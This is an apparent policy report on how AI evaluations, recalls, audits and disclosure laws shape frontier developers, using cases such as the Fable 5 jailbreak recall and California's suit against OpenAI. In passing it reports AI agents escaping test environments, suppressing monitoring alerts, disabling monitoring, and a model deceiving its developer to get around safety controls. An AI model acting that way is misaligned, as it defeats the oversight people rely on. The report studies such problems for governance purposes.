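### Whether earlier evaluations mattered

Anthropic says the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The system card reported that AISI's testers had obtained answers to single cyberattack questions within hours, so its readers could know on 9 June that narrow bypasses existed. Anthropic also said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

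There is no public sign that any of this influenced the decision three days later. Officials may not have known about it, since the people who test safeguards work in different offices from those who can order a recall, and the warning reportedly went straight to a cabinet secretary. Or they may have known and disagreed that the remaining risk was acceptable. Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right, but the first fits the research on assessments well, because a disclosure in a long document does not give officials and developers a shared view of how serious a narrow jailbreak is.

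Some of Anthropic's earlier claims may have made a recall more likely. The company had said that a related model, Mythos Preview, could find severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that this had alarmed regulators around the world. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. An official who believed those claims had good reason to treat any hole in the safeguards as urgent, at least until someone showed how little the safeguards had let through.

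Earlier evaluations probably helped more with lifting the controls than with preventing them. CAISI's researchers already knew Anthropic's models, and both sides had specialists who could examine the report together. Without that experience, officials might have taken longer than 18 days to approve the new safeguards. The order came even though Anthropic had been meeting the Treasury and the Commerce Department, the two departments most closely involved in the recall, for about seven weeks before it released Fable 5.

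### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the recall, President Trump had signed an order meant to make early testing routine. He was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing, describes the final version as scaled back and says the change of plan reportedly followed objections from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

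*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a process in which agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access. The Congressional Research Service cites critical infrastructure companies as an example.

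JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release. Under the order's wording, the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does, so the government might have more than 30 days to object to a general launch. The order also says "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer much less.

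Participation is voluntary. JURIST quotes criticism from Don Beyer, the Democratic co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, while BGR calls a voluntary framework a workable starting point. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises the arrangements supporting the framework, including the NSA's benchmark, and describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

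The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which consult the Commerce Department, among others. This puts the tests closer to officials with power and money, but gives a smaller part to Commerce's CAISI, the civilian office with the longest record of testing these models. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing funds, and that gaps could appear if a major developer stays out or the review is too short to find the risks. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a developer could complete the process without any test of biological misuse or deception.

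### Early testing and sudden intervention

The order does not stop the government from intervening suddenly. Its section on frontier models states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Lutnick could therefore require a licence under export law ten days later, and he could do so again after a model had passed every voluntary test.

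Early testing also can't find every bypass. Once a model is public, far more people attack it, and some of them will succeed where the official testers failed. Given an extra month with Fable 5, testers might have found Amazon's technique, but probably not every technique like it. So developers and officials also need to agree in advance on how to respond to bypasses found after launch.

Anthropic has proposed part of such an agreement with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They would score each jailbreak on four questions:

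- how much capability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could obtain it

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. With a shared scale, Lutnick's staff and Anthropic could have discussed specific points of disagreement on 12 June. But the companies whose products would be scored are writing the draft, and Anthropic's invitation to join is addressed to other companies in the industry. Officials are more likely to rely on the scale in an emergency if they and independent evaluators help write it.

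The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closest to a test of early intervention. CNA reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. The wider release followed in July. The delay was much less disruptive than a recall because no one had yet built a business on the model, and it gave the government time to examine the model before hundreds of millions of people could use it.

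The delay was still an intervention, but it came earlier. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", whereas CNA describes a request, though the difference may have been small in practice. OpenAI responded in the same month that its main competitor lost its best product overnight, and a company in that position might agree to almost any request. The episode is therefore weak evidence that developers will cooperate when they aren't under threat. The government published no finding to explain the delay, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests uncovered a problem, whether OpenAI fixed one, or whether officials just wanted more time.

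The bargain is reasonable for developers if early testing makes a later recall less likely. Fable 5 shows that early testing doesn't guarantee this. The government could make the bargain more credible by promising to give developers written reasons and a short time to reply before it restricts a model it has already tested, except in an emergency.

### Capture, secrecy and favouritism

Close contact can make government testers dependent on the companies they test. Anthropic has offered government evaluators a substantial amount of computing power for their research, and engineers to work alongside them. CAISI's budget is small, so the offer would be hard to refuse. The engineers can help testers set up a model correctly and avoid false results, but they should not choose the tests or help write the conclusions. Governments should also fund enough computing power to test a company that offers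 none.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* warns of a different form of capture, in which only a few models get through the government's review. A large developer can afford staff for months of meetings with the Treasury and the NSA, but a small one can't. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board, so it too comes from an interested party. The concern is still sound, and the route Amazon's warning took illustrates it. An academic who found the same technique would probably have sent it to Anthropic's reporting channel and waited, whereas Amazon's chief executive could reach a cabinet secretary. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it in AI models. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but other companies may doubt that their own warnings would get the same hearing.

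Secrecy has a better justification, because a public benchmark for cyberattacks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But those who can't see a classified result, such as foreign governments, state legislators and hospitals choosing a model, have to take officials' word for it, and researchers can't check whether the finding changed anything. The government could publish the date of a test, the type of risk and the action that followed without revealing the attack method.

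The power to choose early customers is probably the most troubling part of the arrangement. Sam Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI has a commercial interest in choosing its own customers, but he is right to treat testing as a separate decision. A test that shows a model is too dangerous for general release doesn't show which bank or power company should get it first, and a firm that receives a powerful defensive tool weeks before its competitors gains an advantage. Published criteria, such as the number of people who depend on a firm's network, would make favouritism harder.

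Favouritism can work against developers too. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. No public evidence links that dispute to the export controls. But Lutnick gave no technical reason for them, and an official then complained of lost trust, so observers could reasonably wonder whether the government was punishing the company.

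Outside evaluators can get many of the benefits of familiarity with fewer resources. They can meet the relevant officials several months before a launch, ask what decision the officials expect to face, and explain which results would and wouldn't be alarming. For a model like Fable 5, they would tell the Treasury and the Commerce Department that someone will almost certainly find a narrow bypass of its safeguards, and show them how to check what the bypass adds beyond existing tools. Evaluators should give the same briefing to legislators and to officials in other countries, and publish a list of whom they have briefed and when. If a company with a stake in the outcome then warns a minister, at least one person in the ministry will know whom to call for a second opinion.

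## Giving reports legal force

Close contact helps officials understand a finding, but it doesn't oblige them or the developer to act on it. Legislators can create that obligation in several ways. They can make developers publish their safety rules and test results, and make them liable if those documents are false. They can require developers to report to a public authority, which suits information too sensitive to publish. They can require regular outside audits. They can also let an authority demand evidence or restrict a model without the developer's consent.

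These powers depend on one another. A fine for false statements deters little if nobody can see the evidence behind them, and an audit has little effect if the developer doesn't have to act on the result. The American laws passed so far do much more to make developers publish reports than to check the contents.

### Four laws compared

The table lists the main laws that apply to frontier developers. Its thresholds refer to the number of calculations used to train a model.

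| Law | Covers | What developers must report | Who reads it | When it applies | Penalty or other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, critical incidents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for internal risks and incidents | Since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
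| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Independent auditors | Audits from 2028 | A compulsory audit every year |
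| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Safety framework and a report on each model (under the Code), serious incidents | The AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws share core priorities with approaches abroad. The maximum fines differ greatly, though. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the highest EU fine would be $600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

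The rules also differ in who can read the reports. California and New York make developers publish most of what they report, so journalists and evaluators can look for errors. Under the EU's Code, the full model report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. This lets developers include more sensitive evidence, but it leaves the checking to one set of officials.

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under SB 53 or under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

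### California's "trust but verify" law

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Because companies hold much of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify their claims.

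SB 53 relies on developers' own reports more than it provides for checking them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it omits several provisions of SB 1047, including annual third-party audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general write detailed rules. The final version only has the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law also creates no dedicated regulator.

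The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own published framework. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to detect violations, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but it is right about this gap. The law's whistleblower protections are therefore very important. They forbid developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and they let those employees sue.

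Outsiders can most easily enforce a promise to publish a document, because anyone can check whether the document exists. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes one such complaint, by the watchdog group the Midas Project. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and the group says it released its latest models without doing so. It is much harder to establish whether a document's reasoning is adequate. The group's earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, depended on how to read an ambiguous table.

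Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control counts if it leads to death or bodily injury. The breach of Hugging Face apparently injured no one. It might still have counted under the part of the definition that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, but a company's lawyers could argue either way.

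OpenAI asked for a broader law a month after the breach. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should have to monitor models in training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This closely matches what happened in the breach. OpenAI had opposed frontier AI legislation in California in 2024, so the breach seems to have changed its position more than any published evaluation had.

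SB 53 gives the state some information about models that developers use only internally. Large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. But the developer writes the summary, and the emergency office has no right under SB 53 to inspect the systems it describes. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report that combines and anonymises the details of incidents. An evaluator could use it to see which kinds of incident are becoming more common, but probably couldn't trace an incident to a particular developer.

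Singer and colleagues agree that California must strengthen independent assessment and ensure that serious incidents are reported to the government. They also identify practical choices that will determine how much the law achieves, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports. Some contributors now have a stake in those choices. One has joined Anthropic, another works at the emergency office that receives the reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

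### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's strongest action against a frontier developer so far relies on law much older than SB 53. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry, so the state doesn't have to show that the breach meets SB 53's definition of an incident.

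Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI told the public. It alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from one of those environments. System cards contain many such assurances. If the court accepts the state's argument, a developer could be liable for an assurance even where no AI law requires it to publish one.

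OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the breach. The court has not yet tested either side's account.

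The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and that the defendants include two OpenAI entities. If each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be about $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every person who received one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations. The most important request for safety is probably a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

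The case also shows the limits of the power to demand evidence. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to his complaint, the company replied with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office says the company has not answered detailed questions about other attacks. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A subpoena lets the state ask a court to order fuller answers, but that can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

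### The EU's powers over a model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer (Article 91), run its own evaluation of a model (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. None of the three American laws in the table gives officials this combination of powers, although the US government can restrict a model under other laws, as it did with export controls in June.

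Outside findings can formally enter this process through the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model. An evaluator without access to a developer could take its evidence to the panel. The panel doesn't have to act, but unlike a minister's office, it has the expertise to judge technical evidence.

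Most developers show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that adds detail to the Act. Under the Code, qualified independent outsiders normally evaluate models with systemic risk. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for suitable evaluators and found none. A developer that follows the Code therefore has to justify not using outside evaluators, whereas OpenAI's own framework leaves that choice to the company.

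Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show in some other way that it does.

Officials with legal powers still need time and access to use them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier developers. This would shorten the delay between a worrying result and an official request for evidence, but the teams, like any embedded evaluators, would risk growing too close to the developers.

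### Independent verification organisations

California has also begun to decide who is qualified to check developers' claims. SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets evaluators apply to the Government Operations Agency to become independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law calls for organisations to obtain this designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

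SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. Connecticut's pilot programme, which allows up to five such organisations, offers an incentive by letting a company that passes use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. Illinois makes audits compulsory starting in 2028, a year before California's register of auditors has to be complete, so the first ones may take place before there is much agreement about what makes an auditor competent.

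*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how an independent verification organization (IVO) could evaluate an AI system. Before testing, the IVO would record a plan stating its question, the exact system version, its methods and the evidence it needs. A public or independent oversight body would check that the request is proportionate. The same body would decide who qualifies as an IVO. A developer that objects would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

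The IVO then reports what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess because information was missing. "Insufficient evidence" is a valid result, so a developer can't get a clean report by withholding records.

Next, the developer either repairs each problem or gives reasons for disputing it. The IVO retests each repair and looks for new faults the repair may have caused. A panel of other IVOs reviews technical disputes, and unresolved problems stay visible in the record. The developer and the oversight body receive the full report, as does any regulator or court that needs it to act. The public gets a statement of the result and its limits. The finding covers only the version and use that the IVO tested.

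Kalkar and colleagues take parts of this from existing law. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires researchers to show that their data requests are necessary and proportionate, and lets companies propose other data instead. The paper cites a Michigan case to show why access rights must cover whoever holds the evidence. The state's unemployment agency relied on an outside company to run its automated system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely answers.

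The design is thorough, but probably too slow for a frontier release. Disputes over a request for access and a finding could alone take longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release. The paper gives developers a "defined opportunity" to respond but doesn't suggest how many days it should last. An IVO could save time by having its plan approved for a series of models, and a law could let it send the regulator an urgent finding before the process ends.

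Kalkar and colleagues would also have IVOs look well beyond frontier developers. They argue that a focus on catastrophic risk neglects more common harms, such as those from a system that screens job applicants. That is a good reason to evaluate how organisations use AI, but a weaker reason to change an audit meant to inform a frontier developer's release decision, since the same few qualified evaluators would have to cover both.

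Congress is considering compulsory audits too. Under the proposed FRONTIER AI Act, IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says a lower tier of developers, those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit. The bill would also create an emergency power and override state law on three functions, so some of the state laws in the table could be short-lived if it passed.

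Audits need earlier work that legislators can easily overlook. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal law because several of the duties in the proposal, including third-party audits, depend on other steps that it doesn't spell out. The proposal also wouldn't let an evaluator block a release. An auditor without that power can still influence a developer, as long as someone else has to respond to the audit.

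### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the firms agreed to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. It has no legal force, though NDTV Profit quoted Trump calling it "morally binding".

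The accord partly overlaps with the Illinois audits, and its main advantage is that it began more than a year earlier. It may already have had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with four outside evaluators to the accord. But if a signatory dismisses its auditor after a bad report, nobody can fine the company or order it to reinstate the auditor. A company can also decide how much the auditor sees.

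Breaking the accord might still carry some legal risk. If a company tells customers it has an independent auditor and then limits the auditor's access so severely that the statement is misleading, a state could use a consumer protection law, much as California has done with OpenAI's safety assurances. The accord would be evidence of what the company had promised. This would be slow and uncertain, and would work only against a company that kept advertising the promise.

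### What other industries require

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The table gives an American example of each of the four elements that outside AI evaluators most often lack.

| What AI reports usually lack | An example from another industry | What happens with most AI findings |
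|---|---|---|
| A right of access | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | The developer decides whether to invite an evaluator |
| A deadline to respond | The Transportation Secretary must answer the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days | The developer may never answer |
| Verified repair | The drug regulator checks a company's corrections before it closes a warning letter | The evaluator retests only if it gets the new version |
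| Follow-up | The audit regulator can publish its criticisms of an accounting firm's quality controls if the firm doesn't fix them within 12 months | The evaluator needs new access and money |

The National Transportation Safety Board is the closest of these to an AI evaluator, because it investigates accidents but can't order an airline or a railway to do anything. However, the Transportation Secretary has to say in writing whether the department will carry out each of the board's recommendations and, if not, why. The board tracks the response, and if it closes a recommendation it considers unmet, it records the department's action as unacceptable. Readers can therefore see years later which recommendations the department rejected.

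This would be the easiest element for AI law to borrow. A state could require a developer to respond within 30 days to a serious finding from a designated IVO, saying whether it accepts the finding, what it will change and when the evaluator can retest. The state wouldn't have to decide how safe a model should be. The rule would also help outsiders tell whether a developer had fixed a problem without announcing it or had done nothing.

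Under the rule on accounting firms, a firm that fixes a weakness in its quality controls within a year keeps that criticism out of the public record, which gives it a reason to act promptly. The same approach could work for AI flaws that outsiders might exploit, though keeping a flaw secret permanently would prevent other developers from learning from it.

Since 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a recall of most foods if a company won't recall a dangerous product voluntarily. A power like this affects companies' decisions even if officials seldom use it, because companies know they could be forced to act if they refuse.

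The comparison has limits. A food inspector can test for salmonella with a method that both sides accept, whereas evaluators still disagree about how to measure deception in a model. A model can also change several times before an inspection takes place. These differences make it harder to set a safety standard or write a binding order, but they do much less to justify refusing access or leaving a finding unanswered.

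### Whether legal exposure makes reports less candid

A developer's lawyers may respond to these laws by advising it to write less, because its disclosures can be cited against it. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites an OpenAI report from October that the company's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as later OpenAI research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

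But the complaint relies at least as much on OpenAI's reassurances and on what it left undisclosed. It contrasts the company's promises of strict control with what allegedly happened and, according to Xinhua, claims that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents. On that argument, developers can reduce their risk by admitting weaknesses early and not promising too much. They will learn more from the court's reasoning than from the filing. If OpenAI loses mainly because of its own candid research, other companies will have good reason to publish less.

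Vague reports are probably a greater danger than missing ones. A statement such as "we monitor our agents closely" is hard to prove false, so a law that punishes false statements may encourage vague ones. SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for its disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to report specific facts, such as what share of agent activity they monitor and how many planted attacks their monitors missed.

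California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but allows for those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a developer can describe a flaw to the state without telling its competitors. Developers may also redact published reports on grounds that include trade secrets and cybersecurity, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

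The law can also reward disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that third-party verification may reduce a company's exposure to liability, and Connecticut's evidence rule puts that idea into practice. Legal protection for evaluators could also make their reports more candid. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That goes too far, because it would protect an evaluator who carelessly missed an obvious danger. It would be safer to protect only good-faith work that met a published standard.

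Nobody has yet measured how these laws affect candour. Researchers could compare system cards from before and after SB 53 took effect and count how many describe specific failures. They would need to account for models becoming more capable and having more failures to report over the same period.

### Companies' own definitions of safety

The other main objection is that legal force adds little if the company writes the rule. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks but largely lets them decide what those frameworks say. A strict framework gives a company more ways to violate the law than a loose one, so the law may encourage developers to weaken their frameworks at the next annual review.

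Martino Lena finds the same problem in the EU. She argues that the Code requires developers to disclose information at specific steps but often leaves them to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. In one of her examples, from the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI counted the model's refusals during a test of its abilities as successes, which assumes that the model could have done the tasks. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. But another developer could count refusals as failures, report a much lower score and describe its method just as accurately.

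Her other examples are OpenAI's release of Astra, even though the model was harder to monitor, and Anthropic's choice to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release. Both decisions may have been defensible, but neither company had to explain why it considered the risk acceptable, a question that better tests alone can't settle.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgements. Each developer would state what it chose at every point and why. Officials could then spot a company's unusual choice and question it. She doesn't want officials to set fixed safety standards, because the technology changes too fast.

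Her proposal would make reports much easier to compare, but a developer could still give a poor reason and carry on. Regulators will have to decide some questions themselves, particularly how much harm must be at stake before they can act. If companies set that threshold, it may be very high. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach would have fallen far below that threshold.

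Regulators can start with narrower rules that don't require a full definition of safety. They could tell developers how to count refusals, set a minimum testing period for outside evaluators or require a retest before a developer describes a flaw as fixed. The European Commission can also run its own evaluation when a developer's choices look unusual. If the developer counted refusals as failures, the Commission could ask for a version of the model that doesn't refuse and repeat the test on it.

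## Incentives that weaken a report's influence, and remedies

In the United States, developers can still mostly decide who evaluates their models, for how long and on what terms. Because they earn money from those models, they have reasons to prefer some evaluators and findings to others. Evaluators, funders and officials have interests too, and these interests can weaken a report's influence even when everyone involved is honest.

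### Choosing, paying and admitting the evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators can have this incentive even without payment. METR takes no money from developers, but NPR quotes its disclosure that working with non-public models and using companies' products for free "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, leaves the choice to its members, who may bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

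Evaluators may be able to demand little from developers. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". These accounts come from one side, and a developer competing with a rival may hurry its own testers just as much. But SecureBio's figure is specific, and OpenAI could easily correct it if it were wrong.

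Even with more time, evaluators may not control whom they meet. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI set different terms for each of the four evaluators it signed up in November. In many cases, it approves the team's members and selects the employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article relies largely on public announcements, which readers can check. A company has good reason to vet people who will work with its unreleased models. Choosing which employees they interview is harder to justify, because the company may not want them to meet the most useful witness.

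Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. If he is right, employees could be less candid with evaluators even where the evaluators' contract allows private interviews.

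Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has a more familiar conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. NPR points out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's tools, and that the two companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict. A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales, even if Faculty's staff do excellent work. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

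Researchers without any agreement have even less protection. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluation and that developers' policies often discouraged it. According to an open letter covered by the security news site Duo, evaluators feared that a company would suspend their accounts with no chance to appeal.

Evaluators sometimes keep their access after criticizing a developer. METR returned to OpenAI for three weeks in the autumn, after its critical report on the Hugging Face breach. METR also found one of Anthropic's risk claims poorly supported, and Anthropic kept working with it. But METR is unusually well known and well funded, so a smaller evaluator couldn't count on the same treatment. Readers can check whether a developer invited its critics back, and whether the evaluator says who approved its team and how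 long the team had.

### What developers gain from selective disclosure

Companies that publicly promise evaluators editorial independence may privately negotiate to limit it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Both companies had endorsed the evaluators' independence the month before. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports and that it redacts only confidential information. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms.

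That reply confirms part of the story. The distinction it draws is a poor one because new firms have the least reputation to lose by agreeing to soften a report, and readers know the least about them. If Anthropic is worried about inexperienced evaluators leaking secrets, it could review their first reports for secrets without being able to veto other content.

Companies can also publish nothing. The Indian Express reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific safety result for a named model, such as its resistance to jailbreaks, and excluded general statements that the company had tested the model. It found such results for 31 releases (3.6%), of which only nine (1.1% of all the models) had them available by launch. It found no safety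 disclosure at all for 813 releases.

Developers could have tested the other models privately, so the count doesn't show that they failed to test them. Some Chinese models also go through tests that their developers don't publish. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a programme that companies take part in, run by CAICT, a Chinese state research academy. The denominator is also a problem because the nine developers released about 95 models each, and many of these were probably small or minor variants for which a separate safety report would add little.

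SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less. More worryingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. A hospital or foreign government choosing one of these models therefore can't check the developer's results on some of the most serious risks, even if the company tested for them privately.

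Withholding bad results can make commercial sense, since publishing them gives a company's critics something specific to quote. Selective disclosure is easiest to spot by comparing one developer's successive system cards. If a test appears in three cards and is missing from the fourth without explanation, the developer may have replaced it with a better one, or may not have liked the result.

### Alarming results as publicity

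Alarming findings about a model can also help its developer market it. Leicht argues that evaluators and developers both gain from dramatic capability results. Evaluators get attention from journalists, founders and social media, and a headline that a model "could" do something frightening attracts almost as much attention when the model succeeds 1% of the time as when it succeeds 50% of the time. The developer gets outside confirmation that its model is powerful, and can encourage such findings through the access it grants and the results it features in its system card.

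The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats Anthropic's report that its Mythos models found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A government would read this as a warning, but a security company might use it to estimate what the models would cost to use.

Leicht offers no data on how often publicity shapes a test. Alarming results were probably better advertising when governments and companies seldom acted on them, and a developer can't easily control how people react. The claims about Mythos Preview may have made officials quicker to restrict Fable 5, and OpenAI had to hold back Astra's strongest cyber features after calling them critical.

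Readers can discount the publicity by looking for the less exciting numbers. A report written to inform a decision will usually include the model's success rate, what it added to existing tools and how much help it had. Leicht would also like evaluators to focus more on what models tend to do without prompting. That would help address fears about loss of control, but criminals will prompt models deliberately, so evaluators still have to measure what models can do for them.

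### The cost of pausing alone

A developer that stops training or delays a release loses sales and researchers' time immediately. The benefit is uncertain, and if rivals continue, most of the danger remains. Each company may therefore want everyone to pause while refusing to go first.

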